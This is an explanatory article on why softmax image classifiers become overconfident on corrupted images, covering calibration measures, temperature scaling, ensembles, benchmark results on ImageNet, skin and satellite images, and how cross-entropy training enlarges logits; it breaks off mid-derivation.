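# Overconfidence of softmax image classifiers on corrupted images, and what cross-entropy, focal loss and early stopping do to it

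## What do confidence and calibration mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as ten kinds of animal and vehicle or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks that end in a softmax, a formula that turns raw class scores into probabilities. The largest probability looks like a measure of how much to trust the prediction, and engineers would like to use it that way. A car can rely on its other sensors when its camera network gives its prediction a low probability, and a hospital can send scans with low probabilities to a doctor.

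Image classifiers tend to be overconfident, meaning that they are right less often than their probabilities imply. The gap usually grows when the images are blurry, noisy or otherwise unlike the training images. Some proposed remedies rescale the scores after training, while others change the training itself. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well, and early stopping keeps a version of the network from before training ended. Judging any of these remedies requires a definition of overconfidence and a choice of images to measure it on.

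### From logits to confidence

For every image the network computes one number per class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative and they have no fixed scale. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the z's are the logits. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence.

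A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and deer, might give an image the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the classifier predicts "cat" with confidence 0.84.

Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the ranking of the classes but raises the confidence to 0.98. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many confident errors to the exponential, which grows so fast that a small addition to a logit can change the probabilities a lot.

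### Two ways to score a probability

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training images. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over images. Many papers call it negative log-likelihood, or NLL. If the picture in the example shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If it shows a dog, the loss is 2.17. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the expected value of this loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A loss with this property is called proper. Cross-entropy therefore rewards accurate probabilities, at least in expectation and with unlimited data.

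The Brier score is proper too. It sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The example scores 0.04 if the animal is a cat and 1.50 if it is a dog. The worst possible score is 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit, and an image whose correct class received a probability of 0.00001 scores 11.5. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) lists this sensitivity to tiny probabilities as a drawback of cross-entropy.

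Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, define the score as a sum over classes, while the formula given by Ovadia and colleagues also divides by the number of classes. But the scores that Ovadia and colleagues report must be plain sums too, because they reach 0.7 and above on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and dividing by 1,000 would leave no score above 0.002.

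### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of all the predictions it makes at 80% confidence, 80% are right. In symbols, with ŷ for the predicted class, y for the true one and p̂ for the confidence,

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration is defined over a set of images, so the same network can be calibrated on one set and not on another. We can't tell much about calibration from whether a single prediction with confidence 0.84 is right or wrong. A network is overconfident on a set if its average confidence on that set exceeds its accuracy.

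A reliability diagram shows a classifier's accuracy at different levels of confidence. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, say ten bins of equal width, and a bar shows the accuracy in each. The bars of a calibrated classifier follow the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The bars of LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, lay roughly along the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet, a deeper and more modern design, was more accurate, but its bars were well below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may involve only a handful of images.

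Expected calibration error (ECE) puts those counts back in and reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

with n_m images in bin m out of n in all. Suppose that 1,000 test images fall into just two bins.

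| Bin | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| Lower | 200 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.054, or 5.4%. This is within the 4 to 10% range that Guo and colleagues found for most of the networks and datasets they tried, all on clean data.

ECE measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but not their direction. In the table, confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, so the ECE equals the difference between overall confidence (0.924) and overall accuracy (0.87). If the accuracy in the lower bin were 0.85 instead of 0.55, its gap would still be 0.15 and the ECE would still be 0.054. But the classifier would be underconfident in that bin, and its overall confidence of 0.924 would almost match its overall accuracy of 0.93. To tell whether a network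 is overconfident, a reader has to look at the diagram or at the two averages.

The altered example also shows how much the bins matter. Putting all 1,000 images into one bin lowers the ECE from 0.054 to 0.006, because the two errors cancel before the absolute value is taken. Wide bins can make the estimate too low, and *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) describes this for some combinations of dataset and model with 15 bins, a common choice. Narrow bins can make the estimate too high. With a single image per bin, the accuracy is either 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated classifier that always has confidence 0.8 would show an average gap of 0.32. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) works through a toy set of nine predictions whose ECE is 0.104 with five bins. With ten bins, it rises to about 0.18 if a confidence of exactly 0.70 goes into the lower bin.

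The same problem occurs with realistic numbers of predictions, not only with nine. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) ranked several recalibration methods on one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. With bins of equal width, the rankings agreed poorly across bin counts, with a mean rank correlation of 0.37. The correlation was 0.59 with adaptive bins, whose edges are set so that each bin holds the same number of images. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) favour adaptive bins in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* because most of a trained network's predictions fall into the top few equal-width bins, which then dominate the total.

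No estimator removes this difficulty entirely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a hardness result for yes-or-no predictions and a version of ECE with squared gaps. For any estimator, there are data on which its expected value misses the true ECE by a fixed amount, however large the sample. In these data, the calibration gap jumps up and down wildly as confidence changes, and Chatterjee and Barber think standard classifiers rarely behave like that. Published ECE values are therefore usable, but a small difference between two methods under a single choice of bins deserves little weight.

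A more basic weakness of ECE, however the bins are chosen, is that a classifier can score 0 while ignoring the picture. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and a classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7. It is right seven times in ten, so its ECE is 0. A classifier that names all ten animals correctly with full confidence also has an ECE of 0. On the Brier score, the perfect classifier gets 0, while one that outputs the base rates 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for every picture gets 0.46. Careful studies therefore report accuracy and a proper score, such as the Brier score, alongside ECE. A proper score mixes calibration with how informative the predictions are, so a change in it may come from either.

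ECE also ignores every probability except the largest. Pavlovic points out that when a car's network assigns 0.7 to "no creature", it matters a good deal whether the remaining 0.3 is assigned to "person" or "animal". ECE treats both cases the same.

### Temperature scaling

Doubling the logits in the cat example made the classifier more confident, so shrinking them is a simple way to reduce overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities change from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The prediction is still "cat", and accuracy doesn't change, because dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest.

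T is the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images, with the trained network's weights frozen. Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the fitted value is usually above 1, because networks are usually overconfident. Fitting this single parameter reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

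The held-out images are clean, and Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that they come from the same distribution as the test images. T is a constant, so it is the same for sharp and blurred photographs. If blur widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, a temperature fitted on sharp photographs can't correct for the increase.

### Corrupted images and out-of-distribution images

To test a classifier on degraded pictures one needs many of them, with known labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made a standard set by damaging the ImageNet validation images with software. The result, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

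- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", so an average over all five combines pictures whose damage a person would hardly notice with pictures that are barely recognizable.

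Networks tested on the benchmark are supposed to be trained only on clean images. Ordinary augmentation such as cropping and mirroring is fine, but training on the benchmark's own corruptions would make a network look more robust to unfamiliar corruptions than it is. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply one extra corruption per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Some later studies include extras in the test. Ovadia and colleagues, for instance, use 16 types and so 80 versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmark to measure lost accuracy, but it works just as well for calibration. Each corrupted image keeps its original label, so one can compute accuracy, confidence and ECE for each type and severity.

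A classifier that is calibrated on clean images stays calibrated on corrupted images only if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy. Suppose a network has confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.90 on clean images, and blur lowers its confidence to 0.80 and its accuracy to 0.60. The network is less confident than before, but it is now overconfident by 20 percentage points.

From here on, an out-of-distribution (OOD) image is one that belongs to none of the classes the network was trained to recognize, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Every answer the network can give is wrong, so there is no meaningful accuracy to compare with confidence, and calibration is undefined. Even if we counted the accuracy as zero, the confidence of a ten-class softmax could not match it, because the largest probability is always at least 0.1. Ovadia and colleagues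 treat corrupted and OOD images separately and, for OOD images, look only at how confidence is distributed. Mukhoti and colleagues use the term more broadly and count CIFAR-10-C as out-of-distribution, although its labels are still correct.

### Telling two sets of images apart

The usual measure of how well low confidence detects OOD images is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the confidence threshold changes. The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

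AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can stay the same when their values, and therefore calibration, change. For example, a network might assign confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 to three familiar images, and 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 to three images of pure noise. The familiar image has the higher confidence in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. Squeezing all six confidences into the top tenth of the scale turns 0.60 into 0.96 and 0.99 into 0.999. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but the network now has at least 96% confidence in its prediction for every noise image.

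Real networks behave much like this. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a CIFAR-10 network's confidence separated test images from Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 97%, but its mean confidence on the noise was still 77%. For a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the AUROC was 90% and the mean confidence on noise was 91%. On clean images, confidence separated the CIFAR-10 network's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, but the wrong answers still had a mean confidence of 80%.

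Calibration does not imply separation either. The classifier that answers "cat" at 0.7 for every picture is calibrated on its ten pictures, but its confidence cannot separate any group of pictures from another. High separation between clean and corrupted images may not even be desirable. A light fog that does not reduce the network's accuracy should not change its confidence, and the AUROC between clean and foggy pictures should then be near 50%.

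## How overconfident are classifiers on corrupted images?

The standard measurements come from the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that calibration got worse as corruption became more severe, whichever method produced the probabilities. Their networks were fairly small ResNets trained only on the dataset in question. On ImageNet, some designs from 2022 and 2023 are underconfident on clean photographs, and corruption improves their calibration. On medical and satellite images, corruption makes calibration worse again, even for some of the same designs.

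### Two ResNets and 80 corrupted test sets

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, using clean images augmented with random crops and mirroring. They computed the ECE separately for each of the 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

Besides temperature scaling, they tried several other remedies, including dropout and ensembles. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network, normally only during training. They kept it on at test time and averaged the probabilities over 128 random passes. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities from ten networks of the same design that started from different random weights.

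The table gives quartiles of the ECE over the 80 corrupted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 25th percentile | Median | 75th | ImageNet, 25th percentile | Median | 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

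For the plain CIFAR-10 network, confidence and accuracy differed by almost 13 percentage points on the median version and by about 29 points or more on the worst quarter. Predictions on the worst quarter were poor, with Brier scores of about 0.75 or higher. A classifier that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image would score 0.90.

ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so the table alone can't show overconfidence. On photographs of house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's probabilities were more evenly spread with temperature scaling than without it, so the fitted temperature must have been above 1, which lowers the confidence of every prediction. Temperature scaling also cut the ECE on corrupted images by more than half at the median, so the plain network must have been too confident on most of them.

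### What a temperature fitted on clean images can do

A temperature fitted on clean images reduces the calibration error on corrupted images but does not remove it. On CIFAR-10, the median ECE fell by about 60% and the 75th percentile by a little over a third. On ImageNet, they fell by 29% and 21%. These figures compare quartiles of two distributions, so the corrupted version at the median may differ before and after scaling. On both datasets, the proportional reduction was smaller at the 75th percentile, where the plain network's calibration error was higher.

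Temperature scaling still improved the calibration of these two ResNets on blurred images, so the result is less damning than when people sometimes describe it as temperature scaling failing under corruption. But the upper quartile on CIFAR-10 was 0.180, so the rescaled confidence was still off by 18 points or more on a quarter of the corrupted versions. That is about as bad as the 16.5% ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images that Guo and colleagues had set out to reduce.

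### Ensembles and larger networks

Ensembles did best under strong corruption. Their 75th percentile was 0.110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.053 on ImageNet, where it was below even the plain network's 25th percentile. They had no such advantage under mild corruption. On CIFAR-10, their 25th percentile was 0.031, compared with 0.022 for temperature scaling.

Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers confidence only where the networks disagree. If ten networks all give "cat" 0.95, the average is still 0.95, but if five of them give 0.95 to "dog" instead, neither class averages more than 0.5. Networks with different starting weights tend to disagree more on images unlike their training images, so an ensemble can lower confidence on those images in particular, which a fixed temperature can't do.

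An ensemble of ten networks also has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its advantage might have come from the extra capacity. Ovadia and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, in the plain and dropout networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated at medium and high severities. Doubling the filters doesn't match the full capacity of ten networks, but the result makes capacity an unlikely explanation. The number of networks mattered more. Five gave most of the gain, though adding more, up to 50, still helped. An ensemble of five or ten networks takes five or ten times as much computation to train and run.

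On ImageNet, dropout had a better median ECE than the plain network (0.043 against 0.102) but a worse median Brier score (0.754 against 0.733), so its probabilities were better calibrated but less useful overall. The ensemble improved both measures, with a Brier score of 0.667. Dropout looks almost as good as the ensemble in the table, which is therefore partly misleading for ImageNet.

Results on clean images were a poor guide to results on corrupted ones. The clearest example is a test on MNIST that used rotated and shifted digits instead of the usual corruptions. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had by far the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones. It had no such lead on CIFAR-10, where its median ECE of 0.064 was higher than that of temperature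 scaling.

### Images from outside the training classes

Ovadia and colleagues also gave their networks OOD images. They tested the MNIST networks on Not-MNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and most methods put nearly all the probability on one digit.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, the OOD images were house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and some methods did better. Temperature scaling spread the probabilities most widely across the classes, and ensembles also spread them widely while remaining accurate on familiar images. Applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer gave worse results than the plain network. High confidence on wholly unfamiliar images was therefore common on MNIST, but its strength varied by method and dataset.

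Success on the house numbers did not carry over to strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where temperature scaling was well behind the ensemble.

### Newer architectures

ResNets are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, so each early layer combines only neighbouring pixels. Around 2020, researchers began to use designs without convolutions. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and computes how much information each patch should take from every other patch. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with fully connected layers.

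*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers, including both of these designs. The most recent models were among the best calibrated, particularly those without convolutions, whereas Guo and colleagues had left the impression that more accurate networks were worse calibrated. The recent models' calibration also worsened more slowly on ImageNet-C as severity increased. Differences in model size and amount of pretraining (training on a larger collection of images before the target dataset) didn't fully account for this, and Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was a major influence.

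In an appendix, Minderer and colleagues checked whether models were overconfident or underconfident, and found that most became more overconfident as corruption increased. A few models were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE could fall under corruption. They warned against counting such a fall as better calibration, and suspected that label smoothing had caused the underconfidence. Label smoothing is a training technique that replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with something like 0.9, which discourages very high confidence on all images, including clean ones.

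### Classifiers that start out underconfident

Four years later, this exception was the main finding of *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), which tested six ImageNet classifiers and divided them into two groups.

| Model | Group | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | traditional | standard ImageNet only |
| Swin-S3-B (transformer) | traditional | standard ImageNet only |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | traditional | larger ImageNet, then standard |
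| BEiT-B/16 (transformer) | current | larger ImageNet, then standard |
| EVA-S/14 (transformer) | current | larger ImageNet, then standard |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | current | larger ImageNet, then standard |

BEiT and EVA began training by filling in hidden parts of images from the larger ImageNet, which has about 22,000 classes. The three designs in the "current" group date from 2022 and 2023.

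On clean images, the current models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, and ViT reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Reliability diagrams showed that the current models were underconfident, which is unusual. ConvNeXt's average confidence must have been roughly 77%, about nine points below its accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT.

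Hekler and colleagues tested models on all 19 ImageNet-C corruption types at every severity. They fitted the temperature on a tenth of the clean validation images and left the corrupted copies of those images out of the test. Averaged over the 19 types, the ECE of the traditional models rose with every step in severity, as in the 2019 benchmark, while the ECE of the current models fell. The current models' reliability diagrams moved from underconfidence towards the diagonal, and in some cases slightly past it into overconfidence. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even at high severity.

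Two sets of uncorrupted but unfamiliar photographs gave similar results. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer pictures collected by the original ImageNet procedure. The current models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test images, while the traditional models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The current models' ECE stayed roughly stable on this set, while the traditional models' ECE rose sharply. Because the photographs were chosen for ResNet-50's errors, that model's result on ImageNet-A is weak evidence of how it performs on ordinary photographs.

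Part of this apparent improvement may only reflect underconfidence on clean images. Suppose that two networks are both 86% accurate on clean images, one with an average confidence of 77% and the other with 88%. Under blur, both drop to 65% accuracy and lose nine points of confidence. The first network goes from nine points underconfident to three points overconfident, so its calibration error shrinks. The second goes from two points overconfident to fourteen points overconfident.

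Hekler and colleagues found that corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the architectures, but only slightly in the current models and much more in the traditional ones. The current models also started lower, so only part of the measured difference between the groups was present before corruption.

### When recalibration makes things worse

For an underconfident network, the fitted temperature is below 1, so dividing the logits by it raises confidence. This improves calibration on clean images but can worsen it on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no scaling. Methods that fit a curve instead of a single number also worsened EVA's calibration at these severities. Recalibrating ConvNeXt helped on ImageNet-V2 but hurt on ImageNet-A.

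The same method corrected the 2019 ResNet for CIFAR-10 in the opposite direction. Its temperature was above 1, so rescaling lowered its confidence. Confidence also needed to fall on corrupted images, but by more than the rescaling lowered it. For EVA, rescaling raised confidence when it needed to fall under severe corruption. The 2019 finding that a clean-image temperature reduces the error without removing it therefore can't be applied to networks that start out underconfident.

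That is not a reason to avoid ConvNeXt or EVA, because the current models had lower ECE than the traditional ones even after recalibration and on severely shifted photographs. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling, which seems reasonable for photographs resembling ImageNet. A user who expects mostly heavily corrupted images might do better without the scaling.

### Architecture or training?

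Hekler and colleagues also tested ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin images. They started with ImageNet weights, replaced the last layer and trained the networks further on 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. They then applied 15 corruptions at five severities, including some specific to the clinic, such as black corners and printed characters on the image. ECE again rose with the error rate for all four designs, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Minderer and colleagues had credited newer architectures for better calibration in 2021, but this result suggests another explanation.

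The architectures were the same as before, apart from the last layer, so architecture alone can't have produced the unusual behaviour on ImageNet-C. Hekler and colleagues attribute it to training, above all to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. But ViT was also pretrained on the larger ImageNet and was still in the overconfident group, which limits this explanation. Training to fill in hidden parts of images isn't the common factor, since ConvNeXt was trained without it. Augmentation and regularization remain candidates, but the study did not vary them one at a time, and three models per group were too few to separate all these influences.

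Architecture still made some difference, though the transformers weren't always better calibrated. On clean images from four medical datasets, the two convolutional designs were better calibrated than ViT and BEiT. On corrupted skin images, ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE, while BEiT's ECE increased least.

### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026) reports much worse results than any of those on ImageNet. The study tested 16 encoders on four collections of satellite and aerial images, each with 10 to 45 classes. An encoder is a network without its final classification layer, and it turns an image into a list of numbers. The study kept the encoders frozen and trained a single softmax layer on top for each task. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline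 with random filters.

Lehmann and colleagues simulated cloud with shadows, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five severities. The two pretrained groups were practically equal on clean images, in accuracy (0.847 and 0.839) as well as ECE. Under cloud the ECE rose as follows, before any recalibration:

| Pretraining | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
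| Ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The study also reports the signed gap, mean confidence minus mean accuracy. It was positive for almost every encoder, which indicates overconfidence, and it grew with severity. Average accuracy over the 16 encoders fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5. Adding the average ECE to the accuracies at severities 3 and 5 gives rough upper estimates of average confidence, 0.69 and 0.65. Confidence seems to have hardly changed between these two severities, while accuracy fell by more than half.

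At severity 5, cloud covers the whole image, and the ground may be so hard to see that no classifier could be accurate, but a calibrated classifier would then report low confidence. Sensor noise harmed calibration more than cloud did. Motion blur harmed it much less, with an ECE at severity 3 of 0.17 for the satellite group and 0.07 for the other group.

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per dataset, barely changed the average. At cloud severity 3, the average rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite group and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the other group. Individual encoders changed more, from a decrease of 0.066 to an increase of 0.069. Lehmann and colleagues present this as the failure that the 2019 benchmark found, although in that benchmark temperature scaling removed over half of the median error on CIFAR-10.

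Ensembles also helped less than in 2019. In the satellite group they lowered the ECE at severity 3 by about 0.04 on average. Each ensemble consisted of five softmax layers on top of the same frozen encoder, so their predictions had little room to differ. The 2019 ensembles consisted of separately trained networks, and the weak result is not evidence against using those on satellite data. A third remedy, which replaced the softmax layer with a Gaussian process (a model that produces a range of plausible functions instead of one), roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

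Calibration on clean images again barely predicted calibration under corruption. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and at cloud severity 3. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and values around 0 mean unrelated ones. Confidence also became useless for deciding which predictions to hand over to a person. Discarding the least confident tenth of the predictions raised accuracy among the rest on clean images, but this benefit shrank to nothing as corruption increased.

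The disadvantage of the satellite-pretrained encoders is surprising because they were made for such images. Their outputs changed less when the input was damaged, and encoders that were stable in this way tended to show larger increases in ECE. Lehmann and colleagues offer a hypothesis: if the numbers reaching the softmax layer barely change, its confidence can't change much either. But the two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and augmentation, and one encoder, Panopticon, was stable but made the fewest confident errors.

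### For which classifiers does the claim hold?

There is good evidence that softmax classifiers are overconfident on corrupted images if they are already calibrated or overconfident on clean ones. These include the ResNets in the 2019 benchmark and the ViT and Swin models tested in 2025. Nearly all the pretrained encoders tested on corrupted satellite images were also overconfident, at least when only the last layer was trained. The evidence is a little weaker for retrained networks on skin images, because it consists of rising ECE, which doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

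This pattern does not generally hold for BEiT, EVA and ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, where the models are only slightly miscalibrated or are underconfident. Their being newer does not explain these exceptions. The satellite study included a larger ConvNeXt pretrained with DINOv3, a method from 2025, and its ECE reached 0.26 at cloud severity 3 and 0.52 at severity 5. The ConvNeXt architecture alone therefore does not explain the smaller model's results on ImageNet-C.

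In almost all of these results, corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy. Whether a network ends up overconfident depends on the size of that shift and on how underconfident the network was on clean images. Temperature scaling on clean images removes that underconfidence, so we should expect a recalibrated ConvNeXt or EVA to become overconfident under sufficiently heavy corruption too, though less so than a ResNet.

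## Why does training with cross-entropy produce overconfidence?

Training with cross-entropy causes overconfidence even on clean images. The loss on the training images keeps falling as the logits get larger, so training continues to enlarge them long after the network has classified those images correctly. On new images, some of the enlarged logits favour the wrong class, and the network assigns that class a high probability. Many networks that are overconfident on blurred photographs are already overconfident on sharp ones, so blur can't be the whole explanation.

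### Lowering the loss without changing a prediction

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the logits 2, 0 and 0, so its confidence in the first class is 0.787. Multiplying all the weights in the last layer by three changes the logits to 6, 0 and 0, which raises the confidence to 0.995 without changing the prediction. The loss falls from 0.24 to 0.005 if the first class is correct, but rises from 2.24 to 6.0 if one of the other two is correct.

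Larger logits therefore lower the loss on right predictions and raise it on wrong ones, and the net effect depends on what share of predictions are right. The table compares two sets of images on which the classifier always has the same confidence. It is right on every image in one set and on 90% in the other.

| Logits | Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Mean loss, 100% right | Mean loss, 90% right |
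|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.24 | 2.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 2.89, 0, 0 | 0.900 | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 6.00 | 0.005 | 0.60 |

When 90% of predictions are correct, the mean loss is lowest at a top logit of 2.89, where confidence equals accuracy. Increasing the logit further raises the loss on the wrong tenth by more than it lowers the loss on the rest. When all predictions are correct, the mean loss has no minimum. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, where p is that class's probability. It shrinks from −0.213 in the first row to −0.005 in the last. The slope and the loss would reach zero only at p = 1, which requires an infinitely large logit.

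Large networks can usually classify all their training images correctly, but not all their test images. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss on the training images only, so it keeps enlarging the logits well past the size that would give the lowest loss on test images.

### The test loss during training

Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. After 250 epochs, or passes through the training images, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a tenth of its value. Test error and test NLL both dropped at once. Over the rest of training, test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, but test NLL rose again. The network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class.

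Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked NLL separately for correctly and incorrectly classified test images. They cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 150, and the average test NLL rose markedly after that. NLL kept falling on the correctly classified images, so the misclassified images accounted for the whole rise. ECE on the test set also rose over the same period.

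Mukhoti and colleagues also measured the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread evenly across classes and low when one class has nearly all of it. Entropy fell throughout training for both correct and incorrect predictions, so the network became increasingly confident in its mistakes. We would expect this from the table if all the logits grow together.

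Mukhoti and colleagues sorted the training images into 25 bins by the network's confidence at four points in training. Over time, nearly all the images moved into the highest bin. Some were still moving up from lower bins between epochs 300 and 350, although training accuracy had reached 100% by epoch 300. Because the network already classified every training image correctly, the optimiser could lower the training loss only by raising confidence.

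A smaller experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues is much less convincing than the ResNet-50 curves. They fitted a logistic regression with two weights to synthetic points in two classes, after flipping the labels of a tenth of the points. Almost all of its mistakes had confidence above 90%, and they attribute this to large weights. But with a tenth of the labels flipped at random, even a classifier that output the true probabilities would be about 90% confident in most of its mistakes. The flipped labels also prevent any straight line from separating the classes, so the weights here have a finite optimum.

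### Weights that grow without limit

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed this growth mathematically for linear classifiers. A dataset is linearly separable if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. With two classes, the classifier computes a single score, the weighted sum of the inputs, and its sign determines the class. Cross-entropy then becomes the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score if the correct class is the positive one and minus the score if it is the negative one.

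Moving any finite weights slightly in the direction of a set of weights that separates the training classes shifts every training example's score towards its correct class, so every term of the loss falls. The slope of the loss in that direction is therefore never zero, and no finite weights are optimal. With a small enough step size, gradient descent always drives the slope towards zero, which here requires the weights to grow without limit.

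Soudry and colleagues also found how fast they grow. After t steps the weights are approximately

$$w(t) \approx \hat{w}\,\log t$$

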